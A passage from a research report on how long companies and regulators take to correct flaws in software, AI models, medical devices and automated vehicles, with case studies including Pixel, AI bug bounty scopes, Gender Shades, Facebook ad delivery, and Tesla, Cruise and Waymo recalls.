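Pixel received the fix 20 days after ChromeOS users did, then took another 89 days to ship it. Those 89 days were nearly half of the total delay, and the flaw was public for 82 of them. The handover between companies therefore accounts for a fairly small part of the delay.

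Google Project Zero describes the wider problem as "diffusion of responsibility". Suppliers of audio and video decoders often expect the phone's operating system to contain any damage, while Android relies too heavily on its suppliers' code being free of bugs. The companies also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Dolby suggested in its advisory that the flaw raised the risk only in combination with other known Pixel flaws. Project Zero, which had told Dolby that the flaw was highly exploitable, called this inaccurate. Android rated the flaw Moderate, while Samsung rated it Critical. Android has since changed its rules so that future flaws of this type will be rated Critical.

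A flaw in BigWave, a Pixel driver, is a useful comparison because Google didn't need a fix from an outside supplier. Project Zero reported it to Google the same month, and the 2025 edition of Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of reports and fix dates, gives a fix time of 199 days. Google took slightly longer to fix its own flaw than Dolby's, and had first rated both flaws Moderate. In November 2025, Project Zero reported another Pixel flaw with the same security impact, which Google rated High and patched in 71 days (Google Project Zero, 2026).

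Triage may therefore have mattered more than the number of companies involved, though three flaws are too few to establish this. The rating can't be the whole explanation, because Google raised BigWave's rating to High after 90 days and still needed another 109 days.

Ownership limits how quickly a fix can reach users. Google can update some parts of Android through its app store, without waiting for phone makers or mobile networks. Dolby's decoder isn't part of Android, so Google can't update it this way unless the companies change both the licence and who ships the decoder.

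The 2026 edition of Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows how little is known about when fixes reach users. By 3 November it listed 57 closed reports from the year, but only 11 had a date on which the first user's device received protection. All 11 concerned Microsoft, Oracle, Apple or V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome. FreeType, a free library for displaying fonts, closed four reports within four days, which makes it far faster than Microsoft by fix time alone, but the list gives no date on which any user received those fixes. The list also includes six reports that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of which concern Google's own Android and Pixel products.

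### Finding someone to tell about an AI flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model often doesn't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security coordinators and incident databases, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know about existing channels, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

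Some reporting systems accept only security vulnerabilities, some accept only incidents, and others accept a mixture. The instructions often leave the scope unclear. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, but the only detail most request about the model is its name. The developer also needs to know the version and whether the person used it on a website, through a programming interface or inside another company's product. Missing details like these were one reason Windows engineers passed bugs to one another.

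Some flaws affect models from many developers at once. The organisations that receive reports don't normally pass them on, so the finder has to notify every affected developer, often with a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. If a flaw affects eight developers and the finder tells only three, the other five have no failure report. A study of how long corrections take would then leave out the models that are likely to stay faulty longest.

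FLARE-AI, the reporting system they built in response, has six required questions. It can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases, and it suggests recipients based on the systems the finder names. This should reduce misrouted reports and duplicated effort.

Sending a flaw report to several companies could also make each less likely to act, just as psychologists found that people are less likely to answer an e-mail sent to several recipients. This should not happen when several developers each have a faulty model, because each is responsible for correcting its own. But when one company's model runs inside another company's product, both may be able to limit the damage, and each may wait for the other. A record of which recipient had agreed to act would help.

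Longpre and colleagues asked security researchers to report real flaws using early versions of the form, then changed questions that caused confusion. They do not report how long any developer took to fix a flaw, and they leave the form's effects on triage and coordination to future research. The argument that the form would speed correction is therefore based on reasoning about the reporting process, not on measured times like those for Dolby and Pixel.

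### What the AI bug bounties cover

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting flaws. AI companies first used bounties for conventional security problems and have had to decide which model failures also qualify. OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems in March. The table compares it with the policy Anthropic published in May 2026 and Google's programme of October 2025, as described in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

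| Programme | Examples of what qualifies | Examples of what does not |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Outside text that reliably hijacks a user's AI agent, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account restrictions | Jailbreaks, and breaches of content rules with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact |
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |
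| Google's AI bounty | Security flaws and abuse problems in AI products | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, alignment problems |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads. The companies still accept reports of some of the problems in the last column. Google encourages people to report them, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes how the new programme took over AI issues from an older one to make reporting simpler. Anthropic gives an email address for model problems. It promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but sets no deadline for acknowledging messages sent to that address.

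The scope of a bug bounty can be hard to follow, even for careful readers. Google's managers admitted that the scope of their earlier AI rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. SecurityWeek reports that prompt injections are out of scope, whereas Longpre and colleagues write that Google accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack. OpenAI says it may move a report between its safety and security programmes "depending on scope and ownership", so a finder who picks the wrong one should not have to start again. Anthropic (2026) closed a separate disclosure programme and now directs all of its reports to the bounty.

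The invented hospital model would fit none of these programmes well, because it missed too many rural patients without anyone attacking it or getting it to break a rule. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A pattern of errors with no obvious remedy would have trouble qualifying, even though it is the kind of failure most likely to lack an owner.

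Companies pay for jailbreaks when they are especially worried about the result. OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme that offers up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that gets the model to answer all of the company's test questions on biological risks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a similar invitation-only programme. These programmes give outsiders a reason to look for a particular failure and give the company a team that expects their reports.

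Higher rewards do not by themselves speed up correction, because someone still has to triage the reports. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, writes that OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional findings to that amount in November 2026, which should attract more reports. Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, writes that technology companies are receiving large numbers of badly researched reports written with AI, which make the real flaws harder to find. Even a company with a clear owner for every flaw could become slower as a result.

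Anthropic's policy also shows how a vendor can settle who is responsible without correcting anything. Claude Code, its programming agent, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic states that this is not a vulnerability and that the user who turned the mode on is responsible for it. The user can mitigate the risk by turning the mode off, but can't change how the mode works. There are good reasons to let people accept a risk for convenience, but a finder who considers the behaviour a flaw has nobody else to report it to.

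In another case, Anthropic accepts that some flaws bypass Claude Code's requests for permission. In May it was working on a general fix, and it warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if the fix would cover them. One broad fix may well be better than many small ones, but a researcher who counted closed reports would record these flaws as fixed while they were still open.

Anthropic asks finders not to reveal a flaw to anyone without its written permission, although they may report similar flaws to other companies. It sets no deadline of its own for giving permission and refers finders to the guidelines of HackerOne, which hosts the bounty. Project Zero, by contrast, decides for itself when to publish. A finder who has to wait for permission has less of the leverage that Arora and colleagues measured.

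### Twitter's image cropping

Public complaints pressure a company without any private waiting period. Twitter used a machine learning model to crop large pictures in its timeline. In September 2020, users posted pictures containing a white face and a Black face, and the model often cropped the picture to show the white face. Twitter could correct the failure alone because it owned both the model and the app.

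| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2020 | Users' examples spread widely |
| 1 October 2020 | Twitter says that it will rely less on automatic cropping |
| 5 May 2021 | Twitter's mobile apps start showing most single pictures uncropped |
| 19 May 2021 | Twitter publishes its analysis of the model |
| 30 July 2021 | Twitter opens a bounty for finding further bias |

Twitter changed its mobile apps 228 days after the complaints. It had tested the model before release and said at first that it had found no evidence of racial or gender bias. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), the company's later analysis, found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and 8% in favour of women over men. These differences were smaller than the viral examples suggested. Twitter concluded that people should decide how to crop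 their own pictures.

Twitter spent some of the 228 days redesigning how its apps display pictures, which would have taken time whoever owned the problem. The public record doesn't show whether teams inside Twitter also disagreed about who was responsible for the fix. The case shows that a single owner under heavy publicity can still take more than seven months to fix a problem it acknowledged within two weeks.

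The bounty offered a top prize of $3,500. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, showed that the model tended to prefer faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. The contest was therefore good at detecting new failures, but it could do little to speed up correction because the main correction had already been made. It also rewarded evidence of statistical bias, which the 2026 bounties are not designed to collect.

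### Gender Shades and the companies it named

The Gender Shades audit, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. All three made the most errors on darker-skinned women. The auditors followed a procedure much like coordinated disclosure. They sent the paper to the companies on 19 December 2017 with the company names removed, then published the results with the names in February 2018.

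*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

| Company | Days to new version | Gap between best and worst group, May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 66 | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
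| Microsoft | 189 | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 190 | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |

The count of days seems to start from the private notice in December, because Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results at a conference on 24 February. IBM must have begun work before the press coverage, so the prospect of publication may have been enough to make it act.

Of the three companies, IBM released its correction first but had the largest remaining gap in error rates. It reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, whereas the repeat audit found 16.97%. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted the more likely answer every time. A company that checks its own work can choose a measure that makes the correction look complete.

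Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66% and Kairos's was 6.60%. For darker-skinned women, the rates were 31.37% and 22.50%. These results were much worse than those of the named companies in 2018, but the gap does not establish that naming made the difference, because nobody had run the same test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Their products might have improved just as fast from a worse start, or not at all.

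Each company clearly owned and controlled its model throughout, and could offer a new version to every customer over the internet without waiting for a phone maker to include it. The audit changed the companies' incentives, since each could see that its rivals faced the same criticism and might respond first. The improvement therefore supports the idea that publicity makes owners act, but it is little evidence of whether diffuse responsibility had delayed them earlier.

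The auditors also chose one task that was easy to repeat, and a company could do well at it while still having serious problems elsewhere. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces.

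### Repeated audits of Facebook's advertising

Auditors had to test Facebook's ad system several times. In October 2016, the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people from housing ads by "ethnic affinity". Facebook promised to stop this, but when ProPublica repeated the test in November 2017, Facebook still approved housing ads that excluded protected groups. By the definition used here, Facebook had not made a correction, because the change did not work.

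In March 2019, Facebook reached a settlement with civil rights groups that restricted how advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could choose their audience. But advertisers choose only who is eligible to see an ad, and Facebook's software decides which of those people see it. For *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job ads with the same intended audience. In the most extreme cases, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. An advertiser who noticed this could complain or stop buying ads, but could not correct the delivery software.

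*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) compared ads for jobs that required similar qualifications, such as delivery driving for two different companies, so that Facebook could not attribute a skewed audience to differences in qualifications between men and women. The study still found that Facebook skewed the audience by gender, but it found no such skew on LinkedIn.

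The US housing department charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, in a complaint that covered ad delivery as well as targeting. The Justice Department and Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, settled the case in June 2022. Meta agreed to build a system that would reduce differences by sex and estimated race between the people eligible for a housing ad and those who saw it. In January 2023, the two sides announced that Meta had built the system and that they had agreed on targets, which an independent reviewer would check. The announcement came three years and nine months after the charge, but less than seven months after the settlement.

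The settlement gave Meta an explicit duty, a deadline and someone outside the company to verify the work. These may not explain the faster progress, because Meta may have started designing the system while it was still negotiating. The earlier delay also has several possible causes. Meta could change its software but disputed that it had a duty to do so. The penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, gave it little financial reason to hurry. The problem was also difficult, because Meta did not record users' race and had to find a way to estimate it that protected their privacy.

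Meta later extended the system to job and credit ads. In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found racial skew in Meta's delivery of college ads, which the settlement did not cover.

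## Recalls of medical devices and automated vehicles

Meta had no agreed duty to change how it delivered ads until the settlement set one out. Manufacturers of medical devices and vehicles have a similar duty before anything goes wrong, because US law makes them responsible for dealing with safety defects in their products. They can usually change those products, so they are owners in the sense used here. They also have to file dated reports with a regulator, so recalls show how long correction takes when responsibility is already settled. Any long delay needs another explanation, such as the difficulty of the problem or the owner's reluctance to act.

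Regulators use the word "recall" for repairs as well as returns, and the repair for a machine learning system is often a software update.

### Deadlines that start with a decision

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees recalls of medical devices. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps in *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Some of them can overlap:

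1. The manufacturer starts a recall. If the defect may endanger health, it must notify the FDA within 10 working days.
2. The manufacturer tells its customers, then repairs or removes the devices.
3. The FDA rates the hazard, from class I for the most serious recalls to class III for the least serious.
4. The manufacturer reports that it has completed the recall.
5. The FDA terminates the recall once it agrees that the manufacturer has made all reasonable efforts. Its policy is to do this within three months of completion.

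The FDA can order a recall, but has done so only four times since 1990, and not since 1992. GAO counted 3,934 recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers began all of them voluntarily and had identified the problem themselves in 96% of cases.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does the same job for vehicles. A manufacturer that decides its product has a safety defect has five working days to file a report and then 60 days to notify owners. Tesla used all of that time in a 2023 recall of its driver-assistance software, deciding on 5 December, filing on 12 December and scheduling its letters to owners for 10 February, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023). NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect before any recall and can open a "recall query" afterwards to check whether the remedy works.

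The reporting deadlines for medical device and vehicle recalls both start when the manufacturer decides to act, so a company that takes two years to decide and files five days later has met them. The rules set no fixed number of days for making the decision, which is when a company is most likely to argue that someone else is responsible for the problem.

### What studies of AI medical devices measure

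The history of a faulty device contains four intervals, and they differ in how much they reveal about ownership:

| Interval | What can lengthen it | Bearing on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance to recall | Nobody has noticed the fault | Little |
| Awareness to recall | The manufacturer is investigating, disputing or avoiding the problem | Most |
| Recall to completion | Writing the fix and getting it to every customer | Some, if customers have to install it |
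| Completion to termination | The regulator has a backlog | Almost none |

Research on recalls of AI devices has concentrated on the time from clearance to recall. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices the agency had cleared. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, with each recall counted once for each device it covered. Of these recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had found for all devices cleared by the same route.

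That route does not require a manufacturer to test its device prospectively on people. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjustment for the type of company and other differences. Lee and colleagues suggest that the clearance process may overlook early failures. Their finding concerns product quality and detection, however, and an early recall does not show that the manufacturer was slow to correct a fault. A recall in the third month would be recorded the same way whether the manufacturer discovered the fault in the second month and acted quickly or had known of it since before launch.

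In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, after a median of 458 days. Using a statistical model that also accounts for devices not yet recalled, they estimated that a device with reports of incorrect use was, at any given time, 3.33 times as likely to be recalled as other devices. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.97 to 10.71, so the true difference could be anywhere from none to about tenfold.

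A report of incorrect use gives a manufacturer an easy reason to blame the user and tell a hospital to retrain its staff. Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025) examined the recorded causes of 162 AI device recalls in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*. Only two recalls were attributed to use error, while 68 were attributed to software design. Manufacturers that recall an AI device therefore seldom blame the user. But a manufacturer that did blame the user might never have issued a recall, in which case the incident would not appear in the database.

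In another 37 of the 162 recalls (23%), the manufacturer was still investigating the cause. Among recalls of all devices cleared by the same route, the share was 9%. AI failures may be harder to diagnose, or the AI recalls may be more recent, leaving manufacturers less time to investigate.

None of these three studies reports the time from awareness to recall. Individual cases show that this delay can be long even when it is clear who is responsible. Philips sold breathing machines with foam that could break down and release toxic material into patients' lungs. Before it began a recall, the company had received thousands of complaints that it had not passed to the FDA, according to ProPublica. In a smaller case that GAO describes, an FDA inspector discovered in 2023 that a company's warming blankets had burned patients. The FDA sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company started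 its recall nine months later.

### Recalls that stay open after the repair

Lee and colleagues also found that 108 of the 182 AI device recalls were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. This looks like neglect by the manufacturers, but part of the delay may lie with the FDA. GAO measured two intervals for device recalls of every kind, and the last column below is the difference between them:

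| Class of recall | Start to termination | Completion to termination | Start to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (most serious) | 632 business days | 263 | 369 |
| II | 479 | 269 | 210 |
| III (least serious) | 396 | 248 | 148 |

Class II recalls made up 88% of the total, and more than half of their average duration came after the manufacturer reported that it was finished. The FDA overran its three-month goal in 74% of cases. That figure understates how often the agency missed the goal, because GAO counted three months as 90 business days, or more than four calendar months.

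FDA officials told GAO that they lacked staff and put termination on the "back burner" to handle the most dangerous recalls and the early stages of the others. A federal hiring freeze that began in early 2025 stopped the agency from filling three more recall posts. The office had a clear duty to terminate recalls but too much work to do it promptly. A researcher who treated termination as the date of correction would add about a year to the measured correction time of a typical recall, for reasons unrelated to the device.

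The completion date has a different weakness, because the FDA relies on the manufacturer's word for it. Officials said they often skip in-person checks and do not review manufacturers' progress reports. Neither date shows that the change worked.

The averages also leave out the slowest cases. The FDA had terminated 1,408 of the 3,934 recalls when GAO reviewed them, and 62% were still under way.

GAO's figures allow a small test of whether shared responsibility delays the termination of recalls. Two FDA offices must agree before the agency terminates a class I recall, while one office can terminate class II or class III recalls alone. If the second office's approval caused much delay, class I recalls should take the longest to terminate after completion. They took 263 business days, compared with 269 for class II and 248 for class III. The FDA gives class I recalls priority, which could hide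 some of the effect, but the backlog seems to matter far more than the number of offices.

### Tesla and the responsible driver

Vehicle recalls are more useful for measuring the time from awareness to recall, because each filing includes a chronology. Tesla's recall of December 2023 concerned Autosteer, the part of its Autopilot system that keeps a car in its lane. A human driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. The dates come from Tesla's filing and from NHTSA's notice of a follow-up inquiry, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024):

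| Date | Event | Days since the inquiry opened |
|---|---|---|
| 13 August 2021 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into 11 incidents involving parked emergency vehicles | 0 |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 299 |
| 16 October 2023 | NHTSA and Tesla begin to discuss the agency's tentative conclusions | 794 |
| 5 December 2023 | Tesla decides on a recall | 844 |
| 7 December 2023 | New cars receive the changed software | 846 |
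| 12 December 2023 | Tesla files its report and prepares to send the update to about two million cars | 851 |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA opens a recall query | 986 |

The full delay was longer than the 844 days between the opening of the inquiry and Tesla's recall decision, because the 11 incidents had already happened when the inquiry opened. Tesla had new software in its factory two days after it decided on the recall and less than two months after the October talks began, so writing the software can account for only a small part of the 844 days.

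NHTSA spent much of the remaining time questioning Tesla, analyzing crashes, testing vehicles and researching driver behavior. This work was difficult, and some of it would have taken a long time whatever Tesla's attitude. But Tesla could have updated its cars' software at any point, and it did not accept that it needed to. In its filing, Tesla said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation.

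Tesla and NHTSA disagreed about how far the driver's responsibility relieved Tesla of its own. Tesla wrote that with Autosteer on, "the driver is the operator of the vehicle" and is responsible for its movement at all times. NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. Drivers can pay attention, but they can't change how the car checks for attention, so they risk becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. NHTSA treated foreseeable misuse as a defect in the car, which made Tesla responsible for fixing it, and Tesla could change the software.

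The remedy added larger warnings, stricter checks on attention and a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly ignored the warnings. NHTSA listed its doubts in a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It had counted 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. When its testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software.

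One part of the remedy depended on the driver. Drivers could accidentally switch off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. A new setting made the car slow down noticeably when this happened, to alert the driver. On cars already on the road, the setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and a driver could turn it off again while driving. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce two kinds of crash that NHTSA had raised with it, one of which was loss of control on wet roads.

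By the end of 2025, 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update, according to figures in Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That installation rate is excellent for a recall of two million vehicles, but it doesn't measure whether the remedy works.

### Companies that do the driving

A robotaxi has no driver to share responsibility with the company. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her while trying to pull over. Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October, two days after California suspended its permits, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November, covered the collision-detection software on 950 systems. NHTSA recorded the filing on 7 November, 36 days after the crash. Because of the recall, it closed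 its inquiry into how Cruise's cars behaved near pedestrians.

Cruise had acted faster that spring. On 23 March, one of its cars misjudged the movement of an articulated bus and hit it. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, which describes the crash, is dated 3 April, 11 days later.

Cruise was far slower to issue a recall over sudden braking. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* records that NHTSA opened an inquiry on 12 December 2022. Cruise decided on a recall on 5 August 2024, 602 days later. By then it had released several updates that, by its account, made unexpected braking much rarer. NHTSA asked it to file a recall based on those updates so that the inquiry could close. Cruise (2024) disagreed with the agency's conclusion but filed anyway. The 602 days therefore overstate how long Cruise took to first correct the software.

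### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, designs its driving software, operates the cars and owns all of them. Its software tries not to block buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting behind or beside a stopped school bus sometimes concluded that it was in the way and drove on, even though the bus still had its stop arm out. The dates up to the recall come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) and from the notice that opened NHTSA's first inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025):

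| Date | Event | Days since the first known event |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car slows for a school bus, then moves on too soon | 0 |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an inquiry after a media report | 25 |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approves an urgent software change | 38 |
| 17 November 2025 | Every affected car has the change | 56 |
| 2 December 2025 | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall | 71 |
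| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files the recall | 79 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query | 410 |

Up to December, Waymo's response looks like a good example of clear responsibility. The company's own monitoring detected the first event, its engineers found a cause within weeks, and a named committee had the authority to release the change outside the normal schedule. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, with no car owners to notify, and finished before it decided to call the change a recall. Clear responsibility may not fully explain the speed, because NHTSA was already investigating when the committee met.

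The school district in Austin, Texas, was in a weaker position because it could detect the failure and complain about it but could neither change the software nor stop the cars. It had documented 19 school bus violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, sent Waymo an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asking whether it had done so, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. The district also issued $300 tickets, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and at that rate tickets for all 19 violations would have cost Waymo $5,700.

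At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, another Waymo car came upon a school bus in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and asked a human assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

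Waymo's recall had changed how its software weighed blocking a bus against staying put. The mistake in January came from a remote assistant the software had consulted, so the recall's fix could work as designed and still leave children at risk. Waymo was responsible for both the software and the remote-assistance system, so blaming the assistant would not have shifted responsibility outside the company. It could, however, have distracted attention from how the system handles a wrong answer.

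In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished its software change, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

"Most" of the incidents could have come after the remedy even if it prevented many others. The period from the first known event to the end of the rollout lasted 56 days, and another 354 days passed before NHTSA opened the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period, 86% of the incidents would have come after the remedy at an unchanged daily rate, and 61% if the remedy had cut that rate by three-quarters. These figures ignore school holidays and changes in the size of the fleet. Bot Mutiny notes that the totals are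 confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rate.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it. Even if violations have become less frequent, the change is not a correction if some causes remain. An assessment that ended in December 2025 would have recorded a time to correction of 56 days, which now looks too short.

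### Does it matter who is driving?

The table compares these recalls with one that Waymo began in April 2026, after a car encountered a flooded road:

| Recall | Who was driving | Clock starts at | Days to recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, flooded roads | Company | First incident | 4 |
| Cruise, articulated vehicles | Company | Collision | 11 |
| Cruise, response after a crash | Company | Collision | 36 |
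| Waymo, school buses | Company | First known event | 79 |
| Cruise, sudden braking | Company | Start of inquiry | 602 |
| Tesla, Autosteer | Human | Start of inquiry | 851 |

The four quickest recalls all involved companies that operated the cars themselves. That might help because an operator has its own recordings of each failure, receives the traffic tickets, and cannot tell a customer to be more careful. In the waiting game, these all make each day of inaction worse for the company.

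But the braking case does not fit, because Cruise operated its cars and still took 602 days. In the two slowest recalls, the company disagreed with NHTSA about whether a recall was necessary. Both also concerned a pattern across many events, whereas three of the four quick ones followed a single striking incident. Only one recall involved a human driver, so nobody can separate the effect of a responsible driver from the effects of a dispute or a problem that is hard to diagnose. The delays are also measured from different starting points, and those measured from the start of an inquiry leave out the time before the regulator became involved.

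Operating the cars makes a clearer difference to how a company limits risk before a fix is ready. On 20 April 2026, the day of the flood incident, Waymo restricted where its cars could go in bad weather and updated their maps, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). It began the recall four days later, while it was still developing the permanent remedy. When its cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving until it could find the causes. According to Waymo (2026), its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June, and the first software updates followed on 16 June. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

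The restriction let the board take another week to gather evidence without leaving cars on the roads where the failure occurred. Tesla controls its software, so it could also have limited where Autosteer worked. But that would have taken a feature away from customers who had paid for their cars, which is a larger commercial cost than rerouting a company's own fleet.

### Toy companies, distributors and retailers

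The cases so far all involved manufacturers, so they don't show what happens when another firm in the supply chain acts. *Safety hazard and time to recall* (Hora, Bapuji and Roth, 2011) compares toy companies, distributors and retailers in the American toy industry, any of which may issue a recall. The study covers 528 recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, according to *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*, a summary in the business magazine strategy+business.

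Toy companies issued more than half of the recalls but took much longer to issue them than retailers or distributors did. Recalls for design flaws took about 130 days longer than those for manufacturing faults such as lead paint. A firm that recalls a toy because of its design admits its own mistake and may reveal the design to competitors, whereas a firm that recalls a toy for bad paint can trace the fault to a supplier. Firms took about 750 days to recall a toy that had not hurt anyone, and about 150 days less after reports of injury or damage.

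These results suggest that the firm best able to correct a design has the most to lose by admitting it is wrong. A retailer has less to lose and hears from customers sooner. It can also stop selling a toy without knowing how to redesign it, just as the hypothetical hospital can switch off a model it cannot repair. Giving the party closest to the harm the authority to mitigate it could therefore save time, even if another party has to make the correction.

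However, the study measures time from when the toy first goes on sale, so it combines the time to notice a fault with the time to act on it. Retailers may recall toys faster only because they notice faults sooner. They may also handle the simpler cases, such as a batch with the wrong paint, and leave design flaws to the companies that designed the toys. The difference between firms is consistent with an effect of ownership or incentives, but the study doesn't isolate either.

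### Failures that never become recalls

A recall is recorded only after a manufacturer agrees to act, willingly or under pressure. If a vendor and a hospital are still arguing about who is at fault for a model's errors, there is no recall to measure. This censoring is severe because the missing cases are probably those in which responsibility is most diffuse. The hypothetical hospital's 60 missed patients, for example, would not appear in the FDA's recall database if the vendor regarded them as expected errors.

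Recall records also depend on the regulator's judgement. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a 2022 inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The inquiry into Cruise's braking ended in a recall, and Cruise had identified eight collisions that might be related. NHTSA may have had good reasons for treating the companies differently, but a researcher who used only recall records would count the Cruise problem as taking 602 days and miss the Tesla problem.

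Manufacturers can also change software without calling it a recall. Lee and colleagues list such updates as a gap in their data on medical devices, and Tesla released two of them alongside its Autosteer remedy. Some of these updates may be the fastest corrections, in which case recall data understate how quickly manufacturers fix errors. Others may only partly fix problems that deserved a recall.

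According to GAO, the FDA receives between two and four million reports of device problems each year, while GAO's data include fewer than 800 recalls a year. Many reports describe the same fault, or no fault in the device, so the ratio does not measure how often faults are neglected. Because the reports are dated, linking each recall to the first report of the same defect would give the missing interval from awareness to recall. Reports of similar seriousness that led to no recall would provide some of the cases that the recall records leave out.

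## What AI incident databases show about responses to failures

Unlike recall records, public databases of AI incidents start from the harm, so they can include failures that nobody has corrected or even admits to owning. They contain much better information about when a harm happened than about when anyone fixed its cause, which makes them less useful than they could be for comparing how quickly different owners respond.

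### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of news articles and other published documents. People submit the documents, and editors check them and group them into incidents. An incident is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents. Each has a date, a short description and, where the sources identify them, the names of the system, its developer, its deployer and the people harmed.

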